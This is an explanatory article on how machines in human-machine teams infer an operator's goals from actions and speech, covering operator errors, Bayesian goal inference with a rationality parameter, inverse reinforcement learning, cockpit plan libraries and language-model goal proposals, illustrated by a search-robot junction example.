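# Inferring what human operators intend, and tolerating seemingly irrational behaviour, in human-machine teams

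## What it means to infer an operator's intent, and why people seem irrational

Intent inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they say and do. In human-machine teams, a person (the operator) gives directions, and the machine needs to infer intent to fill in whatever the directions leave open. This is difficult because operators do not always give the order that best serves their purpose, or follow through on it. They press the wrong key, forget things, rely on old information and change their minds without saying so. A machine that takes every order and movement at face value will carry out the operator's mistakes, but one that corrects people freely will eventually override someone who was right.

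Such teams already exist in several forms. In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a crewed American fighter, directed an uncrewed YFQ-44A aircraft in flight. The pilot issued high-level tactical directives, which the aircraft's own software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which an operator drives a ground robot by joystick and camera while a drone stands by to help. The machine can also be software. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single scientist at an X-ray facility in the United States guided a group of software agents through more than 50 hours of experiments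 on films of nanoparticles. The agents ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The scientist's objective changed during the work, from finding the spot that scattered X-rays most strongly to tracing the edge of a region.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertools" to "teammate", which he says raises expectations no machine can meet and blurs who is in control. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* considers this objection but keeps the word "team", because people and capable machines depend on each other's work in a way that a soldier and a helmet do not. It cites the response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, where people, search dogs and drones each did a part of the job that the others could not. But it rejects the idea that teammates must have equal authority, and it reports general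 agreement that the human should be in charge. People carry the legal and moral responsibility, and they also work better when they stay engaged.

### Order, action, goal and mission

For example, an operator might be steering a search robot through a damaged building when it reaches a junction. A casualty lies in the left wing, and a gas valve is leaking in the right wing. The operator sees through the robot's camera, moves the robot with a joystick and can also give it spoken orders. The robot carries a gas sensor and can steer itself if its software takes over.

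Here, an *order* is an explicit instruction, and an *action* is what the operator does, such as pushing the joystick. The operator's *goal* is what he or she is trying to achieve, and *intent* is that goal plus the plan for reaching it. The *mission* is the outcome the whole team has to deliver.

An operator's order, action and goal can all differ from one another and from what the mission requires. Suppose the mission is to get everybody out alive, rescuers included, and so much gas has built up that the robot must go to the valve first. The operator has not noticed the gas reading and wants to reach the casualty, who is to the left. Misreading an upside-down map, the operator orders the robot into the right-hand corridor, which leads to the valve, while a thumb resting on the joystick backs it away from the junction. A robot that obeyed the order would defeat the operator's goal but serve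 the mission by luck. A robot that guessed the goal correctly and helped with it would drive to the casualty while the gas went on rising.

Armies have long worked on this gap between human commanders and their subordinates. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, starts from "commander's intent", a short statement in written orders of what would count as success. It is meant to let subordinates depart from the ordered task when the situation changes and still do what the commander wanted. Holder applies the idea to robots with a scale of seven types of behaviour. At the lowest level, the robot carries an object from one point to another, and the order specifies nearly everything it must do. At the fifth, it interrupts its task to recover a casualty nobody told it to look for, which requires some grasp of priorities beyond the order.

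Holder cites a field experiment by Shattuck (2000) on how well people infer each other's intent. Battalion commanders wrote orders that included a statement of intent, and their company commanders planned from them. The company commanders then received two surprise reports. In one, events had blocked their assigned task but left the higher objective within reach. In the other, they had finished easily and early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of 32 responses as matching their intent, but six of those were poor matches, leaving 11, about a third of the total. How long two officers had worked together made no significant difference, and some pairs disagreed about what a word like "delay" meant. The sample is small and the battalion commanders judged responses to their own orders, but it would be odd to expect a robot to do much better from a written order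 alone.

An operator's behaviour carries information about intent at several levels, and reading it at only one level can mislead. Maben and colleagues divide intent into levels that run from *why* (how the operator understands the situation, and the goals that follow) through *what* (priorities and general plans) to *how* (braking, steering, the camera feed). In their example mission, the operator marks a survivor's position, drives straight towards it, meets debris and pulls the joystick back. The joystick movement alone suggests that the operator is abandoning the survivor. At the higher levels, the retreat is part of a detour, because the operator has judged the debris dangerous and put the robot's stability ahead of speed.

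### Why a person can look irrational

There is no agreed standard of rational behaviour for judging an operator. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, survey the definitions and conclude that none serves every purpose. The strictest requires an agent always to choose the action with the best expected outcome, which is impossible in most environments. The economist Herbert Simon instead proposed "bounded rationality", in which people with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate take the first option that is good enough. An operator who takes the first passable corridor is doing this, though it may look like a mistake to someone with a full map of the building.

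An operator's behaviour *seems* irrational to a machine when, given the facts the machine has, it is a poor way to achieve the goal the machine has ascribed to the operator. The operator may be at fault, but the machine may equally have ascribed the wrong goal or be relying on wrong or incomplete facts.

If the operator at the junction says the robot is going to the casualty but then turns it right, towards the valve, there are at least nine possible explanations.

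| Cause | What lies behind the right turn | Would the operator take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The operator meant to push left and pushed right | Yes, at once |
| False belief | The operator thinks the casualty is in the right wing | Yes, on learning the truth |
| Limited planning | The right corridor looks clearer, and the operator has not thought as far as the dead end | Yes, on seeing the dead end |
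| Forgetting | The operator knew where the casualty was and no longer remembers | Yes, after a reminder |
| Attitude to risk | The operator accepts a long way round to avoid a small chance of losing the robot under a weak ceiling | Probably not |
| Incapacity | The operator has fainted over the joystick | Cannot answer |
| Changed goal | The operator has decided to close the valve first | No |
| Deliberate signal | The operator points the robot at the valve for a moment, to draw a teammate's attention to the leak | No |
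| Knowledge the machine lacks | The operator has heard by radio that the left corridor has collapsed and a door in the right wing leads round to the casualty | No |

In the last three rows the operator may be acting well, in which case a robot that corrected the turn would be making a mistake. Caution about risk is harder to classify, because it can slow the task and still be exactly what the operator wants.

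Psychologists and engineers have documented many of the true errors. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) lists false beliefs, missing knowledge, failure to plan ahead and unintended acts as kinds of fallibility that people readily recognise in one another. It adds a less obvious kind, the mistaken goal, where someone confuses what they want with something of a similar description, such as wing B with wing D. In the X-ray experiments, the scientist's errors were mostly slips, misread status and inaccurate estimates. A software agent once corrected the scientist's false belief that the instrument had collected no data. Luthra and colleagues found that 59% to 68% of all error corrections, including corrections of the agents' errors, involved more than one participant.

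Heavy workload makes several of these causes more likely. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) cites a case from December 2023 in which an aircraft had declared a fuel emergency and an air traffic controller, facing a complex and busy situation, missed a chance to land it sooner. The missed chance does not suggest that the controller wanted the aircraft to wait.

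A machine can mistake a deliberate choice for incapacity, even though incapacity seems the easiest cause to recognise. Pilots who choose to leave the controls alone can look much the same as pilots who have passed out. In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air had a pressurisation failure at 23,000 feet, and Garmin's Autoland, a system that can land an aircraft without the pilot, brought it down safely in Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) called it the first activation in service. Automated messages reported that the pilots were incapacitated, but both were conscious. According to the aircraft's operating company, in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, they had deliberately left the system in control as a "conservative judgment".

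A machine can treat occasional slips as random error, but other puzzling actions need a diagnosis. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that people depart from the best choice systematically, through persistent false beliefs, poor planning and temptation, and that a machine that treats these departures as noise may draw the wrong conclusion about what they want. For example, an operator with an outdated map may drive into the right wing five times in a row. Five independent slips in the same direction are unlikely, so a machine that allows only for slips will conclude that the operator is trying to reach the valve.

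*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a machine inferred a short-sighted simulated person's preferences very badly when it assumed the person's errors were just random noise. In the same experiments, the machine in many cases did much better when it assumed the right kind of irrationality, even if it got the strength wrong.

### Two lines of work

Aviation researchers took up this problem in the 1980s under the name "intent inferencing". They worked on it in projects such as Pilot's Associate, an American programme to build software assistants for fighter pilots, and in error-tolerant interfaces, meant to catch a crew's mistakes before they did harm. The operators were trained crews with written procedures, so designers could list many of the likely goals and plans in advance. Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, reached the same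 problem in the 2010s through inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the goal that would explain it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) traces that method to papers by Ng and Russell in 2000 and by Abbeel and Ng in 2004, whose methods select the goal under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Theorists then had to ask what happens when the behaviour is not the best available, and some recast the problem as an assistance game, in which human and machine share a goal that only the human knows. The aviation work deals well with time pressure and consequences. Most of the mathematics, and most of the results on the limits of what behaviour can reveal, come from alignment theory.

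### States, rewards and Bayes' rule

In the mathematics, a *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot being at the junction with the casualty on the left and the gas at a certain level. An *action* is one of the choices available in that state, here going left or right. A *reward function* expresses a goal in numbers by scoring each action in each state. For an operator who wants to reach the casualty, it might give 10 points for arriving and subtract one for every minute on the way.

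The *value* of an action is the total reward to expect from taking it and acting sensibly afterwards. If the left corridor leads to the casualty in two minutes, turning left has a value of 8. If turning right means finding the mistake and coming back, so that the trip takes six minutes, its value is 4. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A flawless operator's policy would be to go left every time. A common assumption about real operators, called *noisy rationality*, is that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that the more reward an error would lose, the less often they make it.

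The machine then uses *Bayes' rule* to estimate the goal from an observed action. For each possible goal, it multiplies how probable that goal was beforehand by how probable the action would be if the operator had that goal. Each goal's share of the total is its new probability. Suppose the operator's announcement has led the machine to give the casualty a probability of 0.8 and the valve 0.2, and that operators turn the wrong way one time in ten. If the operator turns right, towards the valve, the casualty scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the valve 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The valve is now the more likely goal, with a probability of 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

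The result depends on the assumed rate of human error. With the same announcement and the same turn, but an assumed error rate of three wrong turns in ten, the casualty scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the valve 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. This still gives a 63% probability that the operator wants to reach the casualty. The calculation also considers only the explanations that the designer supplied. If an operator turned right because of news over the radio, the machine will treat the turn as either a mistake or a sign that the operator is heading for the valve.

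## How goals are inferred from actions

Bayesian goal inference assumes noisy rationality, meaning that a person's chance of making an error depends on how much the error would set them back under each goal. A fixed error rate, such as one wrong turn in ten, is a cruder description of a person.

### The calculation

The designer first lists the goals the operator might have and gives each one a *prior*, its probability before the operator has done anything. The two goals at the junction are reaching the casualty and closing the valve. Suppose the operator has announced nothing, so each goal starts at 0.5. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) also starts with every goal equally likely.

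The machine then plans for each goal to calculate how valuable each action would be to an operator with that goal. Suppose each minute subtracts one point and nothing else affects the value. The left corridor reaches the casualty in four minutes, while going right takes six because the robot has to double back. If the goal is to reach the casualty, left therefore has a value of −4 and right −6. For the valve goal, the values are reversed. A bonus for arriving would not affect the inference, because it would raise both values equally and only the difference between them matters.

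Noisy rationality turns these values into probabilities. If Q(s, a, g) is the value of action a in state s for goal g, an operator with that goal chooses a with probability

P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b, g))

where the sum runs over every available action b. With the rationality parameter β set to 1, an operator heading for the casualty turns left with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.88. An operator heading for the valve turns left with probability 0.12.

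Once the operator has turned left, Bayes' rule gives each goal a new probability:

P(g | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, g) · P(g)

Here ∝ means "proportional to". The product is 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44 for the casualty goal and 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 for the valve goal. Dividing each by their sum gives the casualty goal a probability of 0.88, which becomes its prior for the next action. If the robot reaches a second junction with the same gap in values and the operator turns left again, that probability rises to 0.98.

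The machine can also predict the operator's next action by averaging the predictions for each goal, weighted by how likely that goal is. After the first left turn, the chance of a second is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 79%. This is lower than 88% because the machine may still be wrong about the operator's goal.

A turn that is equally likely under both goals would not change their probabilities. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, the robot therefore calculates, for each state, how much the predictions of the person's next action differ between the candidate goals. Watching the person is most informative in states where these predictions differ a lot.

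A joystick offers a continuous range of actions instead of two, but the method is much the same. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) compares each movement of the controls with the best movement for each goal. The mismatch is weighted 70% on the difference in direction and 30% on the difference in size, and the probability of the movement given that goal is proportional to exp(−β × mismatch). The system multiplies these probabilities across the whole series of movements.

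### What β does

A higher β means a more reliable operator, so each action is stronger evidence. The table shows its effect in the junction example.

| β | Chance of a wrong turn | Casualty goal after one left turn | After two left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 38% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.998 | above 0.9999 |

When β is zero, the operator chooses at random and the machine learns nothing about the goal. As β approaches infinity, the operator's chance of error approaches zero, and the machine can identify the goal from a single turn.

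At the same β, an operator makes fewer errors when the stakes are higher. At β = 1, an operator takes the worse corridor 38% of the time if it wastes half a minute, 12% if it wastes two minutes, and 2% if it wastes four. The frequency of wrong turns can therefore indicate how much the difference matters to the operator. A flawless operator would turn left whether the left corridor saved ten seconds or ten minutes, so their choices would not reveal this. *Human irrationality* proves that in some situations noisily rational behaviour reveals the reward function completely, while perfect behaviour reveals nothing about it. To benefit, the machine needs the correct β and many observed choices.

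β has no meaning apart from the units of reward. If the designer measured time in seconds, the gap of 2 would become 120, and β would have to fall from 1 to 1/60 to describe the same operator. A β from one system therefore cannot simply be carried over to another.

The formula is also an odd description of how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person could follow it exactly only if they estimated the value of every action perfectly. Such an operator would know that the right-hand corridor takes two minutes longer and still choose it 12% of the time, whereas real operators often err because they misjudge the values.

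### Where the method came from

Early inverse reinforcement learning did not allow for noise in the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumes that the behaviour is optimal and describes every reward function that would make it so. Under such a function, the chosen action in each state must lead to at least as much expected value as any alternative, a condition that Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive. Ng and Russell needed their widest-margin rule because far too many reward functions meet this condition. A function that gives zero everywhere always meets it, since it makes no action better than any other.

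The strict condition does not work well when people make mistakes. If an operator with the same goal turns left at the same junction nine times and right once, only reward functions that make both turns equally good satisfy the condition, so a single mistake cancels the evidence from nine correct choices.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by giving every possible route a probability. They described each route by a list of counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and defined its reward as a weighted sum of those counts. They then required the model's average counts to match those of the people observed. Many ways of assigning probabilities to routes satisfy this, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no route more than the match requires. The result is

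P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the routes. This is noisy rationality applied to whole routes. No β appears because the weights do its work, and doubling them all has the same effect as doubling β. Ziebart and colleagues thus reached the formula without any theory of how people make mistakes, simply by refusing to assume more than the data showed.

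"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests a model that infers drivers' route preferences from their past trips, using 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers who covered more than 100,000 miles. The model learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403. Its most likely route covered 79% of the distance the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. On almost half the trips, the model still missed more than a tenth of the driver's route.

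Ziebart and colleagues also use the same model to infer where a driver is going. For each destination, they compare the routes still open from the taxi's present position with those open at the start. Driving west makes an eastern destination much harder to reach, so that destination becomes less probable. In their example, the drive west nearly ruled out three eastern destinations but could not distinguish between two western ones, whose relative probabilities came mainly from the prior.

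### How closely the method matches human judgement

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) studied how people infer goals from actions. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze on a screen. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal, and compared their judgements with those of four models. All four models used noisy rationality, with a small penalty for every step, but they differed in their assumptions about goals.

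In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that stopped partway and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched the dot travel to a single marked goal one or more times and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

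| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule in the last row did nearly as well as full inference in the first experiment, because most of the paths were easy to interpret. It failed where earlier moves mattered. In some mazes, a gap in a wall gave a short cut to goal B, but the dot went around the wall. When its latest steps fitted A and B equally well, people still rated A almost twice as likely, since a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The models that used the whole path predicted this difference.

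In the first experiment, the model with one fixed goal fitted best at β = 0.5, and the model with changing goals fitted best at β = 2. The fixed-goal model can explain a detour only as noise, so it needs a lower β, which treats the dot's movements as more erratic. A low β fitted to an operator may likewise mean that the machine is missing the operator's real goal.

These correlations show that the calculation resembles what onlookers do in a simple maze, but they do not measure how often the method or an onlooker would be right about a real operator.

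### Random slips and repeated errors

In the junction example with β = 1, each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the casualty by e², or about 7.4, and each right turn divides them by the same amount. A slip therefore cancels one correct turn. After nine left turns and one right, the odds are still nearly nine million to one in favour of the casualty. The method tolerates error in that the evidence still comes to favour the true goal, as long as slips are independent and less common than correct choices.

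The same multiplication gives misleading odds when the errors have a common cause. If the operator with the old map turns right at five such junctions in a row, the odds for the valve are about 22,000 to one, although a single false belief produced all five turns. A lower β only makes the odds grow more slowly. At β = 0.25, they are 12 to one after five turns and 148 to one after ten.

In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, a wrong model of the person sometimes did so much damage that the machine would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that the damage depends on the kind of error. They proved that, when actions vary continuously, a tiny bias placed at exactly the observed actions can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. They also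 proved that if the probability of each action varies smoothly enough with the reward, the error in the inferred reward is, on average, at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. They regard the first case as contrived and the second as more typical, though they give a simple navigation problem that breaks the smoothness condition.

One remedy is to lower β only for suspect choices. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) test this in language model training, where people choose between two answers and a program uses the same formula to infer a reward function from their choices. A second language model estimates the probability that a known cognitive bias explains each choice. The higher the estimate, the closer β moves to zero for that choice. The researchers built training data in which biased answers won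 three times out of four. Models trained with the adjustment picked the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained without it.

However, lowering β can only discard evidence. It would stop the five right turns from counting as evidence for the valve. To count them as evidence for the casualty, the machine needs a model of the false belief created by the old map.

### When several actions amount to the same thing

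The probabilities from the noisy-rationality formula also depend on how the designer lists the options. Suppose the right-hand corridor is wide, and the software lists three equally fast ways into it (along the near wall, down the middle and along the far wall) but only one way into the left corridor. With β = 1, the chance that an operator heading for the casualty turns left falls from 0.88 to 0.71, because the formula now counts three poor options instead of one. For an operator heading for the valve, the chance of a left turn falls from 0.12 to 0.04.

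The inference has changed even though the building and the operator are the same. A left turn now puts the casualty goal at 0.94 instead of 0.88, and a right turn puts the valve goal at only 0.77. The machine infers too much from the left turn, which has few equivalent actions, and too little from the right turn, which has many.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace this distortion to Luce's choice axiom, a rule from mathematical psychology for choices between distinct options. The routes a robot can take are rarely distinct, since any path has countless near copies. The researchers showed 77 participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. The other 37 participants saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The standard formula predicted that the share going left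 would drop to 23%, but it was 41%. The gap was statistically significant despite the small group.

Their alternative divides each route's weight by a measure of how many similar routes surround it, so that near copies count together as one route. It gave a closer prediction, 47.5%, but it depends on how the designer defines similarity between routes. When 12 people each showed a robot arm how to carry a mug, the new method gave steadier results from a single demonstration in two of the three tasks, provided the robot compared that demonstration with no more than about 100 alternative movements. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the standard formula was steadier.

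Applying the formula one action at a time produces a different distortion. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that chooses turn by turn splits the probability equally at the first fork, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. They consider this a fault, and their own model gives each route a third. But if the two routes that share a road are almost identical, Bobu and colleagues' findings suggest that 50, 25 and 25 is nearer to what people do. The better model for an operator therefore depends on which routes that person regards as different.

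## Which goals the machine considers

A goal missing from the designer's list has a prior probability of zero, and evidence cannot raise it. The probabilities of the listed goals add up to one, so when an operator pursues a missing goal, the machine treats the behaviour as evidence for whichever listed goal best explains it.

Suppose the operator at the junction wants to inspect a cracked stairwell in the right wing, but the designer has listed only the casualty and the valve as possible goals. With β = 1 and equal priors, one right turn raises the valve's probability to 88%. If the stairwell were also listed, the same turn would give the valve and the stairwell 47% each, and the robot would have a reason to ask before helping.

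The machine must work out a plan for every goal, so a longer list requires more computation. It also makes mistakes harder to recognise, because almost any mistake is the right move for some goal. If an operator slips and steers towards a store cupboard, a robot that doesn't list the cupboard as a destination can treat this as an error, but one that does may help the operator into it.

### Plan libraries in the cockpit

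Cockpit designers wrote the list of possible goals by hand. A *plan-and-goal graph*, the structure behind Pilot's Associate, has the pilot's broadest goals at the top. Below each goal are the plans that could achieve it, and below each plan are the smaller goals it depends on, down to single actions such as changing a radio frequency. When the pilot acts, the software finds that action at the bottom of the graph and searches upwards for a plan and a goal it would serve. If the search finds a goal the pilot is already pursuing, the software treats the action as explained. If it finds only some other goal, the pilot may have switched plans. If it finds no goal, either the pilot has made a mistake or the designers have left something out of the graph.

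An *operator function model* stores similar knowledge in a network of activities, each with conditions for starting and finishing. As events occur, the software moves from one set of expected activities to the next and compares them with what the operator does. *GT-CATS* (Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer, 1999) traces these models to the early 1980s. A 1986 program used one to follow people controlling a simulated NASA satellite ground station. It explained many of their actions well, but not as well when they browsed display pages. A version for the Boeing 727 was less successful because navigating an older airliner is mostly continuous and does not divide neatly into steps.

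GT-CATS follows pilots of the more automated Boeing 757 and 767, who can often fly the same manoeuvre in several autopilot modes. Callantine and colleagues call it reasonably successful, but after testing it with pilots, they described changes to the model that would explain heading adjustments and altitude settings. An unexplained action can therefore result from a gap in the library as easily as from pilot error.

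The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million US Army project for a future attack helicopter, used the inferred goal to rearrange the cockpit displays. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes its library as a network of all the tasks a crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative ways of performing each. Before take-off, designers tailored the network to the mission plan. In flight, a program called the Crew Intent Estimator compared the crew's actions with templates for other tasks. For example, if the crew began evasive manoeuvres, swung a weapon round and made radio calls, the program could infer that they were reacting to small-arms fire, which the sensors could not detect. It then updated the list of active tasks, and threat symbols replaced navigation symbols on the map.

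Eight pilots flew the system in a full-mission simulator in early 1998, when the intent estimator worked for only one task, reacting to unexpected enemy contact. The pilots rated on a five-point scale how often the software recognised this task when it should have, and the average was 4.15, just above "frequently". The average was 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often it wrongly detected the task when they meant to continue past the threat. Their workload scores averaged 46, against 57 when they flew with the same advanced sensors and automation but no associate. All eight left every display function on, although they could have turned any of them off. These ratings show that pilots will put up with some wrong guesses, but they do not show that the crews flew better missions.

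One reason for their tolerance may have been a row of four small buttons, which showed the software's estimate of the current mission phase and of the most important task for each of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. The crew could press a button to correct an estimate. Pilots rated the display's usefulness at 4.25 out of 5 on average.

Funk and Miller, in *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, argue that a pilot might not trust even perfect intent inference if it worked silently. They give the example of a driver who decides during a conversation to stop for milk. If the navigation system then directs the driver to turn right, the driver cannot tell whether the route leads to the shop, even if it does. They think Pilot's Associate was too autonomous in this respect. The simulator trials cannot show whether they are right, because every crew that flew the helicopter associate had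 the buttons.

A library of goals and plans also leaves out much of how an operator wants the work done. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, points out that cockpit associates assume operators want to reach their goals by the methods in the graph. Schneider's framework adds a ranking of qualities and a list of constraints. For example, two operators may both want to reach the casualty, but one puts speed first and the other the robot's safety. In a study with operators of simulated remotely piloted aircraft, Schneider found that software could estimate their rankings with acceptable accuracy by a rule of thumb.

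Priorities can differ even among experts who face the same event. Researchers used work-domain analysis, an engineering method that maps the purposes, values, plans and equipment involved in a job, to study what an uncrewed wingman would need to understand about a fighter pilot. They took seven Swedish experts through a reconnaissance mission in which the data link to the wingman failed. If they could not restore the link, four would have continued as long as the wingman kept to its search plan, two would have aborted the mission to protect people on the ground, and one would have considered destroying the wingman to protect the information it carried. A machine whose library held only one standard response to a lost link would have been wrong about at least three of them.

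When a plan library lacks the operator's true goal, the software can flag any action that fits no listed plan. The missing goal is harder to notice when it shares its actions with a listed one. Miller reports that the helicopter software needed to get better at distinguishing a reaction to enemy contact from a deliberate attack, which calls for many of the same actions.

### Goals proposed during the task

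Outside the cockpit, people often want things that no designer thought to list. Some recent systems therefore have a language model suggest goals as the task unfolds. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. Its method, a *particle filter*, keeps a changing set of guesses about the person's goal, such as opening the oven or cleaning a plate, and gives each guess a weight.

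The language model receives a description of the scene and a history of the goals the person has completed or rejected. The system queries it many times in parallel and groups together proposals that mean the same thing. It stops when the estimated coverage reaches 0.95, where

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once) / (total number of proposals)

For example, if 40 proposals include two goals that each came up once, the coverage is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. The system discards those two goals and gives each of the others a starting weight equal to its share of the remaining proposals.

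The robot then uses Bayes' rule to update each goal's weight according to how well the joystick's direction matches the movement that goal requires. The robot adds a little assistance once a goal's weight passes 0.8. If the joystick points away from the movement for every goal, the robot leaves the person in full control, and the language model takes the mismatch into account in its next proposals.

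Twelve participants did tabletop tasks, such as opening a cabinet, with the new system, a plain joystick and two other assistance methods. In a scene that the systems had not been prepared for, participants using the new system succeeded every time by their third attempt. When they used a rival system and told it their goal aloud, they succeeded about 67% of the time. Much of the improvement came from the participants' own steering, which the robot recorded and used to write better movement routines. Across the study, success rates and completion times with the new system were similar to those with the joystick alone, but participants spent less time steering. Eleven of the twelve preferred the new system. Participants complained that the other rival, which committed to a single guess, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

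The coverage figure measures how thoroughly the system has sampled the goals the language model can propose. It can reach 0.95 even if the model never proposes the operator's goal, and discarding goals proposed only once removes unusual ones in particular. The check on the joystick's direction catches a missing goal only if it lies in a different direction from all the listed ones, so an operator heading for a stairwell beside the gas valve would still get help reaching the valve.

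Speech can narrow the possibilities further. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) present a kitchen robot that combines what people say with what they do. If someone says they want a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water, a language model proposes dishes that fit both clues. It scores them and revises the list after each step.

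The robot asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the disruption of interrupting. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, H = −Σ p(g) log p(g), which is zero when one goal is certain and log n when n goals are equally likely. The robot asks if H is greater than C × log n, where C is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. With two possible dishes and C at 0.5, it would ask if both were equally likely but not if one had a probability of 90%. It chooses the question that it expects to reduce entropy the most, such as whether the sauce should be red or white.

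Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated meals in which a cook made one of 30 recipes, with an average of about 23 steps. The first row of the table shows results for a version that scored actions without any stated preferences, and the other rows show results for versions that used a small language model.

| What the robot used | Top guess correct | Unnecessary steps per meal |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 50% | 11.8 |
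| Actions and speech | 58% | 4.9 |
| Actions and speech, with questions | 75% | 4.1 |
| Actions, speech and a list of all 30 recipes | 63% | 1.9 |
| Actions, speech, the list and many ways to make each recipe, with questions | 95% | 0 |

A larger language model cut the unnecessary steps to 3.1 in the open-ended version with questions, which is still more than the small model's 1.9 without questions when it had the list of recipes. A complete list therefore helps a lot when a designer can write one. Open-ended inference was also fairly easy in the simulation, because the goals were familiar dishes such as pasta and oatmeal, and the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. In three demonstrations with real people, the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step.

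Language models can also weigh goals that a designer has chosen. In a pilot experiment in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the model started with a 25% probability for each of four goals, and the average probability it gave the true goal rose with every update. The researchers assigned participants only three of these goals and none from outside the list, so the experiment did not test how the model performs when a person's goal is missing from the list.

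### Goals that change midway

A machine that assumes a fixed goal is slow to detect a change of mind, because it gives old evidence as much weight as new. Suppose the operator turns left at five junctions like the first one, then decides to close the valve and turns right at the next two. At β = 1, the odds are still about 400 to one that the goal is the casualty. A common remedy is to assume a small chance that the goal changes at each step, and to move that share of each goal's probability to the other goals before each update. With a 5% chance of switching, the valve's probability reaches 78% after the two right turns.

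Allowing for goal switching makes the machine less tolerant of slips. After the first of those right turns, it would put the probability that the casualty is the goal at 69%, even if the operator's thumb had merely slipped, whereas a machine that assumed a fixed goal would still put it above 99.9%.

In many tasks, some earlier actions remain useful after a person changes goals. Chopped fruit, for example, can go into a smoothie or a parfait. The robot in *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore tries to identify which past actions still matter. It has a list of recipes and a large collection of action sequences for making each one. It keeps up to three selections of the person's past actions, each made up of actions that could belong to the same recipe, and adds each new action to every selection.

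If none of these selections still fits a recipe, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then drops past actions, starting with those that the fewest recipes use, until the remaining actions and the latest one fit the same recipe. For its own next steps, it gives priority to actions that would help with many of the remaining recipes. This leaves the more distinctive steps to the person, whose choice among them reveals the new goal.

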